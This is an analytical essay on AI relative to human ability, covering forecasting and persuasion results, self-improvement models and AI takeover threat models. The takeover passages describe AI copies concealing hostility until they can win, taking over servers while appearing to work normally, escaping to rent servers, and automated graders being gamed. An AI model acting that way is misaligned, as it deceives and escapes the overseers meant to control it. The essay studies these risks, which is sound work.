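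Training may also be an obstacle. Suppose an AI learns from a reward that arrives only at the end of a plan, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. A plan of 100 steps then reaches the reward less than 1% of the time, so the AI has very little to learn from. As of 2022, this kind of training had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to teach language models to reason and to carry out long tasks on computers, so the obstacle is less severe than it looked, at least where a machine can check the result.

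The argument from chaos is weak because a good strategist does not need to predict everything. A sailor can cross an ocean without a forecast for the whole voyage by reacting well to each day's weather. Similarly, an AI that predicts no further ahead than people do could still gain a great deal by reacting a little better each day. Barak and Edelman would reply that people with AI assistants would react better too. That seems right, but it again depends on the assistants being trustworthy and about as good as the opposing AI.

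There is also evidence that more skilled forecasters can predict further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues on "superforecasters", the people who do best in forecasting tournaments. At 300 days ahead, they could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. If differences among humans can extend the horizon fivefold, the best humans are unlikely to have reached the limit of how far ahead prediction is possible.

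### A test on forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable with two predictions. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes both predictions as already falsified or soon to be.

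The closest test of the forecasting prediction is a series of tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters and a large number of AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two combined forecasts did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

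| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap has almost disappeared since the essay came out. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could surpass the professionals by mid-2027. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead in the latest season was far too small to be statistically significant. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

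Two other comparisons are slightly more favourable to AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score, a measure of error, of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Humans had taken the top two places in the previous cup, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports. A cup has only about fifty questions, though,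 so luck plays a large part in who wins, and entrants compete as individuals.

The forecasting prediction has therefore survived so far, but narrowly. Parity does not show which side is right about the ceiling. If trained people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, bots should catch up with them and then stop improving. Otherwise, bots should surpass them. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an Economist article about the cup, identifies the key question as whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can cross.

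The tournaments will need many more questions to answer this question. In the spring, Metaculus compared the teams on 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their scores ran from −4.87 to 2.37. If later questions vary as much, it would take about 1,300 of them to distinguish a one-point lead from a tie. Many of the questions also have little to do with geopolitics, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. All of them had answers within a few months, so they provide almost no evidence about the ten-year strategies that Barak and Edelman had in mind.

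The most useful forecasts for planning are about what would happen if somebody took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. An AI that can predict who will win an election may therefore not be able to work out how to change the result.

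### A test on persuasion

The evidence on persuasion gives less support to the idea that there is little room above human ability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June and since extended, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a person or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

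To find strong opponents for the AI, the researchers held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

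| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the public tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI restricted to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without restrictions | about 13 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI's average. But when the AI had to write at the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its lead seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without restrictions and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were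 false.

This is also a good measure of how much speed helps. The AI typically wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. That made the AI more than 500 times as fast, but it changed opinions only about one and a half times as much. Tripling the number of claims added about four points. Tripling it again might add a few more points, but participants would soon be unable to read all the claims.

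The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

Most of the effects did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

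These results refute the idea that expert humans are already about as persuasive as anyone can be in a typed conversation. They also count against the scepticism about manipulation that Barak and Edelman illustrated with the difficulty of persuading a dog to part with a bone. Unlike dogs, people can follow an argument, which may make them easier to manipulate.

These results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interest. Changing your mind about a policy does not do that. Giving away 21 pence of an unexpected pound comes closer, but people who give to a children's charity usually want to help children. A real test would be whether an AI is better than a skilled fraudster at getting a pensioner to transfer her savings, or at getting an engineer to hand over a password when doing so would get him fired, but ethics committees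 will not approve that experiment. The prediction also allowed people simple automated tools, whereas the study stopped them from pasting in text they had prepared. Since the AI's advantage came from volume, a debater with a file of ready-made paragraphs might have closed much of the gap.

### Intelligence and power

Being more intelligent than others is different from having more power over what happens. An AI that is the best strategist in history but runs on a computer with no connection to anything has far less power than a much duller one that controls a country's electricity grid. The same distinction applies to people. Barak and Edelman note that societies do not choose their most intelligent members as leaders, and that Joseph Stalin had nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor make the distinction central to their case because they think people's power over the world has come from their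 technology, not from changes in their brains.

If they are right, ordinary precautions could address much of the danger. Barak and Edelman criticize research on AI takeover for concentrating on giving AI the right goals and neglecting prevention and deterrence, which people use against burglars. They suggest using AI to write provably secure software, which would also help against human criminals. Even a very persuasive AI has to reach people to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that communication platforms can require proof of identity, and that the companies that build persuasive AI may gain more influence from it than anyone else, because they decide which positions it will argue for.

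Still, intelligence is one of the main ways of getting power. The strategist in the sealed computer might talk its way out, as Vinge feared, or be so useful that its owners connect it without any persuasion. *Human-level is not the limit* adds that if success depends on something else, such as determination or courage, developers can train AI to have more of that too. How much power an AI can gain through intelligence also depends on how much people have already handed over to AI. A brilliant AI would have had great difficulty taking over the world of 1950, when almost nothing was connected to a computer. It would find the task much easier in a world where AI already runs the banks, laboratories and power stations, and people have more reason to let AI run them as it improves.

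## How long would AI stay near human level?

The argument that the main danger comes from vastly superhuman AI depends on the assumption that AI will not stay near human level for long. Estimates of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence range from a few months to several decades.

If AI stays near human level for thirty years, someone who qualifies as an accountant at the start of that period will spend most of a career competing with AI accountants and may retire before superintelligence arrives. Parliaments will have time to pass laws about AI, see them fail and amend them. The problems of human-level AI will be the main AI problems for a generation. If AI stays near human level for only six months, many firms will still be choosing an AI accountant when a far more capable system is released, and human-level AI will matter mainly as a step toward superintelligence.

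Even two or three years near human level would give researchers and governments some time to react. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) show why speed matters by imagining the past century's events squeezed into ten years. In this scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

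### The record of games

MIRI's main example of AI staying near human level only briefly is the board game Go. MIRI says that within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

But professionals occupy only the top of the human range. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, measures from beginner level. The first Go program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs probably played better than human beginners, though records from that period are poor because programs seldom entered tournaments. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, so AI took more than thirty years to cross the human range. The crossing took eight years if measured from about 2009, when a new search method had made programs respectable opponents for amateurs.

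AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's study, has made similar counts for other tasks:

| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Weakest professionals | Best professionals | About 1 year |
| Go | Respectable amateur | Superhuman | About 8 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 years |
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 50 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
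| Classifying photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Measuring from a later starting point does not always make the period near human level much shorter. Chess programs could already compete with some people in the mid-1960s, but took about forty more years to become clearly superhuman.

When to start counting the time AI spends near human level depends on the question. For jobs, the count should start when AI is about as good as the weakest person who earns a living at the task, because employers have no use for beginners. That favours MIRI's way of counting. Much of the difference between beginners and professionals is practice, so the human range is much narrower if it means what different people could achieve with the same training, which also favours MIRI's approach. But to measure how much warning the world will get, the count should start earlier, because a program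 that plays at a beginner's level is already evidence that programs can play the game.

MIRI also points out that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human. But that is the training time of one program, which researchers had spent half a century learning how to build. The field as a whole took much longer to get from its first beginner-level program to its first superhuman one.

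Games are weak evidence about how long general AI would stay near human level. Go is one skill, whereas human-level AI needs thousands. If AI crosses the human range in a year for each skill but enters it in different decades for different skills, the overall stay will be long. But general AI could also cross the range faster than Go programs did, because it could help research how to build better AI, whereas people did all the research on building better Go programs.

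### A model of AI improving AI

AI research is fully automated once AI can develop better AI without human researchers. A simple model shows how fast AI might improve after that.

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research the AI can do on a fixed set of chips. Let *C* be cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far. The model assumes that

A = C^r

where *r* measures how well research pays off. If *r* is 1, doubling the total amount of research doubles *A*. If *r* is 0.7, the same doubling makes *A* only about 1.6 times as large, because the easy discoveries have gone. The model also assumes that the speed of research is proportional to *A*, since AI is doing all of it.

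To double *A*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But by then the AI is also working twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last. When *r* is above 1, the doublings get quicker, and when it is below 1, they get slower. If the first doubling takes three months, the model gives these results:

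| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.6 years | About 13 years |
| 0.83 | 11 months | About 5 years |
| 1 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1 month | About 19 months |
| 1.9 | 5 days | About 10 months |

People who use this model often treat *r* = 1 as the line between an intelligence explosion and a fizzle, and over an unlimited time it is. At *r* = 1.2 the model even fits infinitely many doublings into about 27 months, which is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point. The difference is less sharp over ten doublings, which take about three and a half years at *r* = 0.9 and about two years at *r* = 1.1. How long AI stays near human level therefore depends much less on which side of 1 the true value of *r* is on than on whether it is far below 1.

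The model also holds the number of chips fixed. If companies kept building data centres, AI would improve faster than the table shows, and the difference would be largest in the rows where progress is slow.

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good, but nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence. This is partly because *A* can rise in two ways. AI can become cheaper to run, which gives the developer more researchers of the same ability, or it can become more capable. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, admit that it is unclear how a single number should combine the two. A thousand times as many competent researchers would be a formidable organisation even if each were still at human level.

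### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, rely mainly on estimates of *r* that Ho and Whitfill made in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three subfields, *r* could well be below 1.

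Other estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Erdil and colleagues put *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, for computer chess, which has the best data. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a figure of about 1.25 from the same group's work on several kinds of software.

All of this evidence comes from years when researchers' computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from bigger computers. If so, the true *r* with a fixed number of chips is lower than estimated. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, a crude measure that could bias the result either way. Other simplifications make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements that developers make to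 a model after its main training run. Most also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, though a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

Using Ho and Whitfill's averages and a first doubling of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Their version of the model adds a parameter for how much additional researchers speed up progress, and the value they use implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This seems to conflict with their remark that additional researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the speed, the same calculation would give nearly two years, which is still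 a short time.

### Bottlenecks

The most important objection to the model is that research needs computing power as well as researchers. An AI company tests new ideas by training models with them. Suppose it has enough chips to run twenty large experiments at a time. If its staff grows from a thousand people to a million AIs, it can choose and design its experiments much more carefully, but it can still run only twenty at a time.

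Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much limited computing power would hold back AI research, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power are good substitutes, so a company with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. In an alternative model, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, the two are almost perfect complements, like lorries and lorry drivers, so extra researchers would achieve very little without extra chips. The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can show what will work in large AI models.

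The evidence is mixed on whether cheaper experiments can teach AI researchers nearly as much as expensive ones. Researchers have often predicted the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might improve these predictions. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs. Most of the rest went on experiments and other training that the public never saw. A company would be unlikely to spend so much on experiments if it could learn nearly as much from cheaper ones.

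Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. A leading model can take three months or more to train, while at *r* = 1.2 the tenth doubling takes about one month. Developers can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding ways to train faster, but nobody knows how much this would help.

AI may also be much better at some parts of the research than others. Suppose that two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts", in which AI progress speeds up sharply and then stalls until AI learns to help with the rest.

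These bottlenecks make the fastest rows of the table hard to believe. They are a reason to expect AI to stay near human level for years rather than months, but a weaker reason to expect decades, because companies keep easing the limit on computing power by buying more chips.

### How much AI research does AI do now?

AI already does a lot of the work of AI development. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second measure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

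Even if the 26% figure is correct, research could be only about a third faster, because the remaining work would take just as long even if AI did its share instantly. The share's rapid rise matters more than its current level, because the maximum speed-up increases quickly as the share grows.

The last part of AI research may be the slowest to automate. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that coding is only one part of AI research, and a shrinking part of how people at AI companies spend their time. He thinks other important tasks, which are messier and take longer, could lag behind by many years. He also describes a rule of thumb from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. When AI succeeds half the time on a set of tasks, it typically completes a third of them every time, a third sometimes and a third never. A company could let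 the AI retry the tasks it sometimes completes, but it would still need people for those it never completes.

Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws a similar distinction between mediocre and good AI researchers. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he says that AI can already match a mediocre researcher fairly well, but that mediocre researchers are not very useful. He thinks AI mostly lacks a good researcher's intuition about which experiments will work and how to set them up.

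Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether AI is already improving itself enough for its progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or more chips. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. To raise a model's score by one point, developers need software that is roughly 15% more efficient. To sustain the acceleration, each additional point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive, enough to produce the next 15% gain in efficiency. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the researchers estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself but seems to be getting closer.

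This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Ho that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI has already passed it. Another estimate they list, 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to about 18%.

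The 9% figure is no more certain. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the figure at about four. People sometimes misjudge how much AI helps them, and producing more code is not the same as making more discoveries. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, but so far they have disclosed very little.

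### Forecasts of the gap

Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and he thinks AI would probably beat all humans at any job it is given within a year after that. His median date for this second milestone is later, about 2033, partly because he allows for scenarios in which the gap is much longer.

His reason is that he expects automated researchers to make four or five years' worth of progress, at today's pace, in a single year. That would be hard to do through software alone. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of the leap from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to Anthropic's Mythos. Greenblatt estimates that Mythos took a little over a thousand times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. To repeat that leap without more chips, AI researchers would have to match all the software progress of those years, then make enough further discoveries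 to replace a thousandfold increase in computing power.

Patel doubts that smarter researchers would have sped up past AI progress much. He says many people were trying to get AI to reason in 2022, but the methods only worked once developers had enormous amounts of computing power. Greenblatt replies that researchers would have succeeded sooner if they could have run each experiment as soon as they thought of it, without bugs, and that plentiful computing power partly makes up for careless work. Both points are plausible, but neither is enough to determine whether the speed-up would be twofold or fivefold.

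The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published an even faster scenario, *AI 2027*. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), AI in that scenario becomes vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task within a year of the full automation of coding, which is only one part of AI research.

AI researchers in general are more doubtful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a survey by Grace and colleagues that asked about the chance of explosive growth two years after the arrival of machines with roughly human-level abilities. The median answer was 20%, and the answers had changed little since earlier surveys. The question was about growth, not the AI's own capabilities, so a researcher could consistently expect both superintelligence within those two years and slow change in the rest of the world.

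If Greenblatt is right that AI better than everyone at every job is four or five years of ordinary progress beyond full automation, then it would arrive four or five years after full automation even if automated research didn't speed progress up, as long as today's pace continued. AI would stay near human level for decades only if progress slowed a great deal, perhaps because companies ran short of electricity or money for new chips, or if the distance were much greater than Greenblatt thinks.

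### Better research without general superintelligence

Reed gives a reason to think the distance is greater. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but argues that general superintelligence would not quickly follow, because getting good at most things takes practice. An AI in a data centre can practise programming all day and check whether its code works, but it cannot practise running a large company or winning an election.

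Reed argues that more efficient learning would not solve this, because the necessary data do not exist for most jobs. The internet contains a huge amount of code, which is what programmers produce, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion, for which there is plenty of strategy advice online. A model that learns from this advice gets good at writing advice that sounds right, but not necessarily at winning.

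An AI company might build a simulated test of political skill and have its AI researchers improve the next model until it did well. But without real voters, the company could not tell whether the model had become a better politician or only better at the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. It already happens in programming, where checking is comparatively easy. According to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test of software engineering.

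Reed also thinks that some of the information does not exist until people act. Many of the millions of potential customers for a new product, for example, do not know whether they will like it until they see it, so a company has to put it on sale to find out, however much an AI thinks about it first. He therefore expects superintelligence only after companies have used AI throughout the economy and collected data on how it performs.

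Greenblatt expects skills to carry over more than Reed does. He sees current models as fairly good scientists in general, with extraordinary ability in a few areas, not as narrow specialists. Reed also considers the reply that AI researchers might invent a better way of learning on the job, since a person who joins a new company has no data on it either but is usually useful within months. Reed doubts that they could, because they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method works best.

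This is the weakest part of Reed's case. Companies already run many copies of an AI for real customers, and those copies could in principle share what they learn. If an AI needs as much practice as a person to become an excellent hospital manager, ten thousand copies in different hospitals could collect a career's worth of experience in a day or two. They would still have to wait to see how their longer-term decisions turned out, and the hospitals would have to agree to share their data. Reed's argument therefore supports a delay of years in many fields, and perhaps longer where results take a decade to appear, but not a permanent limit.

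The delay would also vary greatly between skills. An AI can find out within seconds whether it has broken into a test computer or proved a theorem, so it could become vastly superhuman at hacking and mathematics by practising entirely inside a data centre. For years afterwards, it might still be no better than a competent person at managing a hospital.

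## Could AI at roughly human level cause a catastrophe?

AI might stay near human level for years because computing power is limited, so the dangers it poses at that level matter. A single human-level AI would not be much of a threat to civilisation. It would be about as dangerous as one clever criminal, and no clever criminal has come close to bringing down civilisation alone. A catastrophe from human-level AI would therefore have to depend on something besides the ability of one system, such as the number of copies, who gives them orders, or how much work people have handed over to them.

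### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then helping to run Open Philanthropy, argued that "merely human-level" AI could defeat all of humanity because there would be so much of it. He left aside whether AIs would attack people and asked only who would win if they did. He reasoned that very few things could end civilisation even if they tried, so anyone who thinks AI could do it should worry even without a theory about its goals.

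His estimate relies on the fact that an AI takes far more computing power to train than to run, much as a textbook takes far more work to write than to photocopy. He based his figures on Cotra's forecasting report. Training the first human-level AI would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy at human speed would take about 10^14 operations per second. The computing power that went into training could therefore run the AI for

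10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years.

That is enough for 317 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky pointed out that this is over a hundred times the number of personnel in the US armed forces and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The calculation gives a total amount of work, and the number of copies running at once depends on how many chips the developer has. If training took a year, the same chips could run 317 million copies at once. Doing the same training in three months would require four times as many chips, which could run about 1.3 billion copies. The inputs are also very uncertain. If a copy needs ten times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, the total falls to 32 million copies for a year.

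Readers asked him how a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run copies of the AI. He replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run on fewer.

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei expects that the computers used to train "powerful AI" could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the projected size of computer clusters by about 2027. For his main thought experiment, he imagines a country of 50 million geniuses who think ten times as fast as the rest of the world.

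| Assumption | Copies at once | Speed compared with a person | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, if training took a year | 317 million | 1 | 317 million |
| Amodei, per million copies, low speed | 1 million | 10 | 10 million |
| Amodei, per million copies, high speed | 1 million | 100 | 100 million |
| Amodei's imaginary country | 50 million | 10 | 500 million |

The last column understates how the copies compare with paid workers, because a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year and a copy can work all of them. But a developer would be using many of its chips for customers and experiments. The two men roughly agree, but this isn't independent confirmation, since both start from the idea that the computers that trained an AI can run a great many copies of it.

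### Does such a population still count as human-level?

Taken one at a time, Karnofsky's copies are roughly human-level, since each can do roughly what a person working remotely can do. Amodei's copies are somewhat above that level. Each is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, better than the most capable people at any work done through a computer, and at least ten times as fast as a human. In Bostrom's terms, each is therefore a modest speed superintelligence.

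Hundreds of millions of competent AI workers that cooperated well would outperform any company or government, so Bostrom might call them a collective superintelligence even if each were only roughly as capable as a human. Karnofsky and someone who fears only superintelligence may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

The difference between human-level and vastly superhuman AI still matters in practice. If every copy of an AI is about as capable as a human expert, a human expert can understand any one of its plans, but there are far too many plans to read. A developer can reduce this problem by hiring more reviewers or using other AIs to sort through the plans. It would be in a much worse position if the plans were beyond the understanding of any reviewer it could hire.

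### What the copies would still need

A company can switch off several hundred million AI copies running in its data centres, so they are not yet a rival power. Karnofsky thought that hostile AIs would first need what he called an "AI headquarters", a place where no one could stop them from running servers, doing research and building equipment. They might get people to rent property for them, through payment or deception, or take over a company's own servers while appearing to do their normal work. He expected them to behave well until they had a real chance of winning, just as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail.

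Keeping the number of copies small might not remove the danger. If there were plenty of computers and few AIs, an escaped copy would have little competition for servers. It could earn money, rent more servers and run more copies of itself. But people cautious enough to run only a few copies would presumably also monitor who was renting computers.

Karnofsky's argument assumes that the AIs would all be on the same side, although hundreds of millions of people never have been. Copies of one model may well have similar goals because they have the same training, but models from rival companies might not. If AIs pursue their goals single-mindedly enough, even a small difference in goals could end their cooperation and give people time to react. Karnofsky acknowledged that it was unclear whether the AIs would cooperate, but he thought broad cooperation was reasonably likely because developers use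 such similar training methods.

Large numbers of AIs would also be hard to use. If a commodity trading firm received a million new employees tomorrow, it would have no jobs ready for them, and most would get in one another's way. Even if they were well organised, they would have to wait for laboratory results, factory deliveries and building permits. AIs could manage other AIs, and firms will probably have some years of practice with smaller numbers first, so the difficulty looks more like a delay than a permanent obstacle.

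A government that expected another country to get human-level AI first might find that intolerable, and both might move their research to guarded sites with their own power supplies. Soldiers would then be on hand to shut the AIs down. But a fortified site full of servers, staffed by a few isolated people, would also closely resemble the headquarters that Karnofsky thought the AIs would have to find for themselves.

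Amodei thinks that his "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power, partly because present models seem to have a mix of humanlike tendencies instead of one fixed goal. He worries more that AI will behave unpredictably. For instance, an AI might conclude that it is playing a video game in which the goal is to defeat everyone else. He argues that some strange behaviours will be persistent and well organised, and that some of those will be destructive.

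Karnofsky's argument shows that enough human-level AIs could be very dangerous if they cooperated, but not that they would cooperate. It is most convincing if AI stays near human level for years and spreads through the economy. If superintelligence arrives within months of human-level AI, that many human-level AIs may never have time to build up.

### Abilities that matter more than general level

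In a 2022 report on AI that seeks power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoided making either human level or superintelligence the threshold. He was concerned with systems that have three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
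- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is accurate enough to represent what it could achieve by gaining power over people.

Carlsmith's first criterion requires advanced capability at only some tasks. An AI could be the best engineer in the world, plan well and understand its situation, yet still misread a neon sign one time in ten. It would not be human-level on a strict definition, let alone superintelligent, but it would meet Carlsmith's criteria. Meeting them does not make a system hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that the argument is conditional, and that a capable AI need not seek power or resist being stopped.

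A weakness in an AI is reassuring only if the AI would need the missing skill to cause harm. Go programs could beat the best professionals even though they had a basic blind spot that much weaker players could exploit once they knew about it. The first chess programs to defeat grandmasters probably had worse intuition than their opponents and won by searching through far more moves. An AI may likewise be able to break into computers or speed up research without some of the skills that people use for those jobs.

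According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an AI's power depends on its autonomy, resources, delegated authority and coordination with other systems, as well as its abilities. Wide use can add to the danger, because if several power grids rely on one model, the same error may occur in all of them on the same day.

Judging AI by specific abilities can miss dangers, because nobody knows all the abilities that could make a system dangerous. A developer can test for the skills it expects a dangerous system to need, but the AI might cause the same harm in some other way. An AI's general level of ability is a crude measure, but it provides some warning about abilities that nobody thought to test.

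### Catastrophes that people direct

Amodei sorts the risks from his imaginary country into five groups, and only one requires the AI to have intentions of its own. Two others involve people using obedient AI to destroy things or seize power, and the last two are economic disruption and the side effects of very rapid change.

An AI that knows only what a competent specialist knows could be useful to a terrorist, so superintelligence would be unnecessary. At present, someone with no scientific training who wants to kill as many strangers as possible would have to find an expert willing to help, and most experts would refuse and call the police. An AI that follows any instruction, which Amodei describes as a country of mercenaries, would provide that help.

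How much this raises the risk depends on what currently stops such people. Human-level AI removes the main obstacle if they mainly lack expertise, but it helps less if the difficulty is getting materials, doing the practical work and avoiding notice. Defenders would have AI experts too, though they have to protect every target and an attacker can choose just one.

Seizing power may require even less ability. A dictator depends on soldiers, police officers, censors and tax officials, and regimes have fallen when enough of them stopped obeying. To replace those people, an AI would only have to be roughly as good at their jobs and more reliable at following orders. Censors and tax officials mostly work at desks, so AI could replace them well before robots are good enough to replace soldiers.

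This danger depends more on how far the people who control AI are ahead of everyone else than on how far the AI is above human level. If every large country has similar AI, none of them can easily dominate the rest. But each government might still be able to dominate its own citizens, who would not have comparable systems.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of their future without a coup, an attack or even a misaligned AI in the usual sense. Governments and economies serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, firms need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people may also have less influence through their wages and votes.

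Suppose a town council starts using AI to draft its budget. The drafts are good, so the council stops replacing accountants who retire. Ten years later, nobody at the council can tell whether a budget is sound, the companies that bid for the town's contracts also use AI, and the councillors approve whatever the AI drafts. They can still legally reject a budget, but they could not write another one. Each decision was sensible, and the AI never had to be better than a competent accountant.

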